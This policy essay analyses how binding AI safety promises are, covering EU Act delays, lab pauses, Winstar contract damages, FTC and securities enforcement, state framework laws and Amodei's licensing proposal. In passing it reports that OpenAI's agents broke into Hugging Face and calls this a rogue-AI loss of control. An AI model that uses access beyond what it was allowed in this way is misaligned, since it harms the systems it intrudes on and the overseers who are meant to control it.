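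Lack of clarity was a real problem, since a firm can hardly build a compliance system around a standard that does not exist. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the official reasons for the delay included giving companies the technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that businesses had been worried about the August date for the same reason.

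The companies that asked for the delay in 2025 also hoped the EU would use the time to simplify the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry still complained that deregulation was too slow after the Parliament approved the changes. The changes mostly postponed the companies' duties rather than reducing them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called them "more cosmetic than real" and thought Brussels had only gained time.

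Fear of losing a race explains much less here, because the Act would have bound every competitor in the European market from the same date.

Companies' requests are easier to establish than their preparations, which they did not have to publish. The new standards should help to distinguish between the two remaining explanations. Companies that were waiting for clarity should start work when the standards appear, well before December 2027, while those that were waiting for easier terms will ask for another delay. The postponement did not cover every duty. European banks welcomed it, but still had to tell customers from August 2026 when they were dealing with a chatbot, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

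Frontier labs faced a different part of the Act, the duties for general-purpose models, which began on schedule in August 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a detailed code of practice on how to meet them. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the Act. Fourteen months later Zuckerberg drafted the Accord, which is far vaguer than the code. This suggests that clarity was not Meta's main concern. Vague wording is less risky for a company when a breach carries no penalty, but the lack of a penalty is also one reason the Accord's terms were easier than the code's.

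### Labs that acted first

Labs have sometimes acted on their own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety. OpenAI's November account describes a pause in September, "at a real competitive cost". It is unclear whether these were separate pauses or one that continued.

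OpenAI slowed part of its work in August when no law required it and no rival had agreed to do the same. This counts against the claim that no lab can ever slow down alone, but it doesn't show that a lab would do so for long or without a frightening incident. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time, on 3 September, so the pause did not keep a finished product from customers.

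The cost of the pause to OpenAI is also hard to judge. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Astra was so popular by 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power. A pause in training could have freed some computing power for paying customers. But Altman was also discussing a joint pause with rival labs at the time, which suggests he thought a longer pause would be too expensive for OpenAI alone.

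Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a less dramatic example but may last longer. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with them. He also says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in adopting it. This gives a company a reason to move first. The account is Amodei's own and has no figures, but researchers are scarce and labs would hate to lose them. The mechanism probably works best for practices that researchers can see and that don't slow their work.

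### Whether binding law would favour the leaders

Some of the largest labs have asked for binding law, which seems odd if they are only waiting for easier terms. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern the pace of frontier development more generally. Its terms are much stricter than the Accord's, and Anthropic would have to meet them.

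The usual reply is that strict law can protect the companies that ask for it. Suppose a required risk assessment costs $20 million a year. A lab with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of it on the assessment, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may instead expose the public to regulatory capture.

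Amodei has repeatedly argued, as Lawfare notes, that rules should reduce the hurdles for smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. This answers the simplest version of the charge, because an exemption would protect the start-up in the example, but it would not protect a well-funded challenger close behind the leaders. If every lab has to slow down together, whichever is ahead at the time is more likely to stay ahead. Amodei himself says an advantage of coordinated pacing is that frontier developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position.

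Some historical evidence supports the labs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but it notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep competitors out and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. It also expects a regulator to face pressure from groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried mainly about weak rules, not rules that were too hard on newcomers.

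By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a speed limit that helps the leading labs is not captured regulation if it also makes a disaster much less likely. A bill's details would reveal more about capture than its general purpose. A limit based on what a model can do would affect a newcomer only once its models were as capable as the leading labs'. A requirement to use an expensive auditor approved by the existing labs would burden the newcomer much earlier and do less for safety. If Congress takes up such a bill, the amendments the labs' lobbyists request will be better evidence of what the labs want than essays by the labs' executives.

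## Legal means of making a deal binding

Congress may take years to pass any such bill, but courts and regulators can already hold the government and the labs to some of their promises. If the government breaks a contract, it may have to pay damages. A lab that breaks a public promise may face action from a regulator, its own shareholders or a state attorney general.

### Winstar and the savings banks

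The leading case on broken government promises arose from the American savings-bank crisis of the 1980s. Hundreds of savings banks, known as thrifts, had become insolvent, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to pay all the depositors. So regulators encouraged healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones.

A rescuer took on more debt than it received in assets, so regulators let it count the gap as an asset, called "supervisory goodwill". Suppose a thrift with $10 million of capital took over one that owed $100 million and had assets worth $80 million. Without the goodwill, the rescuer would have owed $10 million more than it owned. With $20 million of goodwill, it still had $10 million of capital and met the regulators' requirements.

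In 1989 Congress passed a law that stopped thrifts from counting this goodwill. Some rescuers raised new capital and many failed, according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*. Three rescuers sued the government for breach of contract. In its 1996 decision, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted that regulators had seized two of the three, while the third had avoided seizure by raising private money.

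Seven of the nine justices held the government liable. The government had argued that it could give up its power to change the law only in unmistakable terms, and that it had not done so. Justice Souter, writing for four of the seven, answered that the regulators had promised to bear the cost if the law changed, not to keep it unchanged, which left Congress free to legislate.

Souter also rejected the defense that the 1989 law was a general measure that happened to affect some contracts, because much of the law's purpose was to release the government from its own bargains. A court would therefore be more likely to excuse the government for restricting all chip exports than for cancelling one AI lab's deal.

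### Why the thrifts got money

The thrifts asked for damages rather than the return of their old accounting treatment. An order restoring that treatment would have stopped Congress from protecting depositors against banks whose capital existed only on paper. The federal court that hears large contract claims against the government can also generally award only money. Damages let Congress correct a bad rule while the firms that had relied on it recovered some of their losses.

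In practice, compensation was slow and often small. The 1989 law led to about 122 lawsuits, and about 33 were still pending in early 2006, according to a Justice Department brief. In the case the brief addressed, the courts had refused to return the investors' money because they thought any breach was immaterial and repayment would be a windfall. In another case, the owners of a thrift claimed up to $560 million in lost profits, but the trial court awarded them $8.8 million in costs (Justice Department's *Bank United v. United States*).

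Delay alone can remove most of the value of a damages award. The government generally owes no interest for the years before a judgment unless a contract or statute provides for it. If Tern won back the $200 million cost of its data centre after ten years, the money would be worth about $77 million today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The officials who broke the deal may also have left office by then, and taxpayers, not officials, pay the damages.

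### Which AI deals are contracts

To win a case like *Winstar*, a lab would have to show that both sides meant to bind themselves, that each gave something in exchange, and that the officials had actual authority to commit the government. Without that authority, the officials' promise would not bind the government, even if the lab reasonably relied on it.

The Pentagon's agreements with the labs come closest to being binding, since they are written bargains with an official buyer. But government contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience and pay only for work already done, so a lab can recover its costs but not the profits it expected.

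Nvidia had no contract to enforce in April 2025, because it had designed the H20 to fit a general rule that officials were free to change. The 15 per cent deal that followed looks more like an exchange, but officials published no text, and the ban on licence fees makes it doubtful that they had the authority to agree to it. A licence by itself is a permission that BIS reserves the right to withdraw.

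The Accord is almost certainly not legally enforceable, because the government promised nothing in return for the companies' commitments. Neither is pre-release review, because the executive order bars anyone from enforcing it in court. The testing agreements with CAISI are harder to classify. They are signed, but a lab would struggle to prove a financial loss if, for instance, CAISI took too long over a test.

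Officials could deliberately include a *Winstar* clause in a deal. Tern's licence might require the government to pay any data centre costs Tern has not yet recovered if the government revokes the licence for any reason other than a breach by Tern. Congress would probably have to authorise this, because officials may not promise money it has not made available.

### Public promises and the Federal Trade Commission

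The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. This power can cover a voluntary promise if the company publicises it and customers rely on it. If Tern's website states that an outside evaluator tests every model for thirty days, but the evaluator gets only five, the FTC could call the statement deceptive.

A statement that Tern "aims" to test for thirty days is much harder to prove false than a statement that it does. Tern could also change its website first and then cut the testing without deceiving anyone. When Anthropic openly dropped its promise to hold back models until safeguards were ready, it let down people who had relied on the promise, but openness is a strong defence to a charge of deception. The FTC can therefore make companies describe their safety measures honestly, but it can't make them keep those measures in place.

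The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook, now Meta, accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An order can thus turn a firm's vague promise into a precise duty with a heavy penalty, but only after the FTC has caught the firm breaking its word once.

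In October 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as part of an investigation that began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Investigators could use the marketing materials and incident records to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

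This investigation is the first real test of whether the FTC can enforce AI safety promises, and it is at an early stage. A subpoena demands information but does not establish that anyone lied. The investigation may also focus on privacy or ordinary security failures and never address the promises that the labs made to governments.

Enforcement by the FTC may also depend on officials' favour. The FTC's chairman helps to lead the task force that oversees the Accord. Anthropic warned prospective investors that the government would probably continue to scrutinise it disproportionately, and on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Curi thought the demand seemed to confirm the warning. But the FTC's spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands, so the demand is weak evidence that the agency singled Anthropic out.

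### Promises to shareholders

Anthropic was pitching a share sale to investors on the day of those demands. A company that sells shares to the American public has to file a document describing its business and its risks. If the document contains a false statement that matters to investors, those who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. They can also sue over later statements, but they then have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

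This gives a lab something to lose that officials do not control, because investors bring the claim and a court decides it.

However, investors can recover only if they lose money. If Tern skips a test and nothing goes wrong, its share price may even rise. Judges also tend to dismiss claims based on general boasts such as "safety is our priority", and a company can protect itself by warning investors that it may change its safety policies at any time, though such a warning also shows how little those policies bind it. Anthropic has already warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

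### Laws that enforce a lab's own framework

At the Seoul summit, labs promised to publish safety frameworks, and some legislatures have since made these compulsory. California did so in September 2025 with SB 53. IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, after its governor insisted on an amendment that brought it close to California's law. The European Union's AI Act already included duties on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

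| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Nearly the same companies | Anyone offering such a model in the EU; extra duties start at about 10²⁵ operations |
| What they owe | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Documentation for all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the most capable |
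| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Enforcement so far | None apparent | None possible yet | None apparent |

Under California's SB 53, a lab has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under New York's RAISE Act, regulators can write detailed rules themselves, while California's regulators can only recommend changes to the legislature (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

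A code of practice accompanies the EU's AI Act. Signing the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta did not sign, but the Act still binds it, so it must show compliance by other means.

### How firmly these laws bind

The American fines are small. Tern stood to gain $40 million by skipping one test. Even if California were certain to catch Tern, the state would have to prove 40 separate violations and impose the maximum fine for each to cancel out the gain. In Europe, a lab with revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million for one infringement. The American laws probably depend more on the embarrassment of a lawsuit than on its cost.

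Breaches can also be hard to find. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends SB 53, saying that it is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that later laws can build on, and that it leaves technical choices to the companies because they have most of the expertise. But Ziosi also accepts that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

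The Hugging Face breach almost immediately exposed a gap in SB 53, which did not cover it (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because the law treats losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that expects stricter rules anyway may want to influence them, but the request also exposes OpenAI to new duties.

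Framework laws, which require a lab to follow its own framework, give it a reason to write a vague one. xAI set a numerical limit on how often a model could answer dishonestly, which a prosecutor could check against test results. A lab that promises only "appropriate" safeguards is much safer in court. A lab can also rewrite its framework on its own, although in California it has to publish the new version and justify the change.

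The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. That argument is reasonable for the choice of tests but less convincing for the choice of evaluator or the duty to publish results, because neither goes out of date when a new model appears.

### Whether Congress will override the states

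Illinois has since passed a similar law, and lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed others, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many labs to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would give the three states with such laws something like national influence.

Federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law, could end that. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws a year ago, but such an order cannot repeal them. In June 2026 two members of the House, one from each party, proposed suspending state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but it offered more in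 exchange by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models.

Congress had passed neither by early December, so the state laws stand. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the companies, rather than Congress, were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders (2026), in *Mike Johnson Told the AI Companies to Regulate Themselves*). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, but any bill still needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto (Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

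If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, the labs' frameworks would become voluntary pledges again in California. A lab might also hesitate to spend heavily on complying with New York's law while a federal override remains possible, although it would lose little by keeping the measures that Europe requires anyway.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei has moved in stages towards supporting tougher laws. In June 2026 he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that fell short of high safety standards. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month, proposed that each frontier developer publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators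 and assigning them to labs (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). The Accord instead lets each signatory choose its own auditor.

The November proposal goes further because it covers models before anyone outside the lab can use them. As Parekh (2026) describes it in the newsletter *AI*, labs would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when training or internal use begins. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. If a model was too dangerous, the government could stop the training run. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train.

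Several features would limit officials as well as labs. Amodei wants a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. Anthropic, which had ninety minutes to comply with the BIS directive in June, has an obvious interest in such a process, but it would also protect Anthropic's rivals. Amodei also prefers to base limits on what a model can do rather than on computing power, because this rewards a lab for improving its safeguards. States could go beyond the federal law in most areas, and complying with that law would not protect a lab from lawsuits over harm.

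Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following this framework voluntarily. One is a 14-day version of the proposed speed limit on using AI to build the next AI. Until a law exists, though, this is another pledge that Anthropic can change on its own.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

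Sacks had given a more specific reason in October, when a bill that he said Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But the bill defined a frontier model as any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and he warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

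Sacks is right about fixed limits on computing power. Suppose training at this scale costs $50 million now and the cost halves every two years. In six years it would cost about $6 million, which many start-ups could afford, and the law would cover them even if their models were far behind the best. The objection is weaker against the November proposal, which uses capabilities to set the pace of development. It would still matter if a bill used computing power to decide which companies must pay for assessments and evaluators.

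It would also be strange for Anthropic to seek private advantage through a power that could stop its own training runs, unless it expects to meet the standard more easily than its rivals.

### Four instruments compared

The table applies the three tests of credibility to the firm's promise under a pledge, a framework law and licensing. For contracts, it applies them to the government's promise, as in *Winstar*.

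| | Can others see a breach? | What does a breach cost? | Who can change the terms? | How quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge, such as the Accord | Only if the firm reveals it | Reputation and perhaps officials' goodwill | Mostly the firm | Days |
| Contract with the government | The firm can; outsiders may not | Damages, often years later | Both sides together, or Congress if the government pays | Weeks, if both agree |
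| Framework law, such as SB 53 | Partly, through published documents and whistleblowers | A fine, small in America and large in Europe | The firm rewrites its framework; lawmakers change the law | Weeks for the framework, a year or more for the law |
| Licensing, as Amodei proposes | The regulator can, if its testers are good enough | The release or the training run | The regulator, within limits set by Congress | Months |

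Licensing puts the most at stake for the lab, so it depends most on officials behaving predictably. A licensing law that let an agency refuse a model without giving reasons would recreate the problem of the secret review framework, with more legal force. Congress could reduce this danger by setting a deadline for each decision, requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court. The agency could then update its tests every few months without being free to change what a lab is entitled to expect.

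Contracts could cover the part of the bargain that a licensing law does not. If Tern has to build an expensive secure facility to meet today's standard, a *Winstar* clause could compensate it if officials require a different design next year. Tern would then have less reason to delay building, and the government could still tighten the standard. The compensation should cover only what Tern spent on the facility, because paying for lost profits as well might make every stricter safety rule too expensive to adopt.
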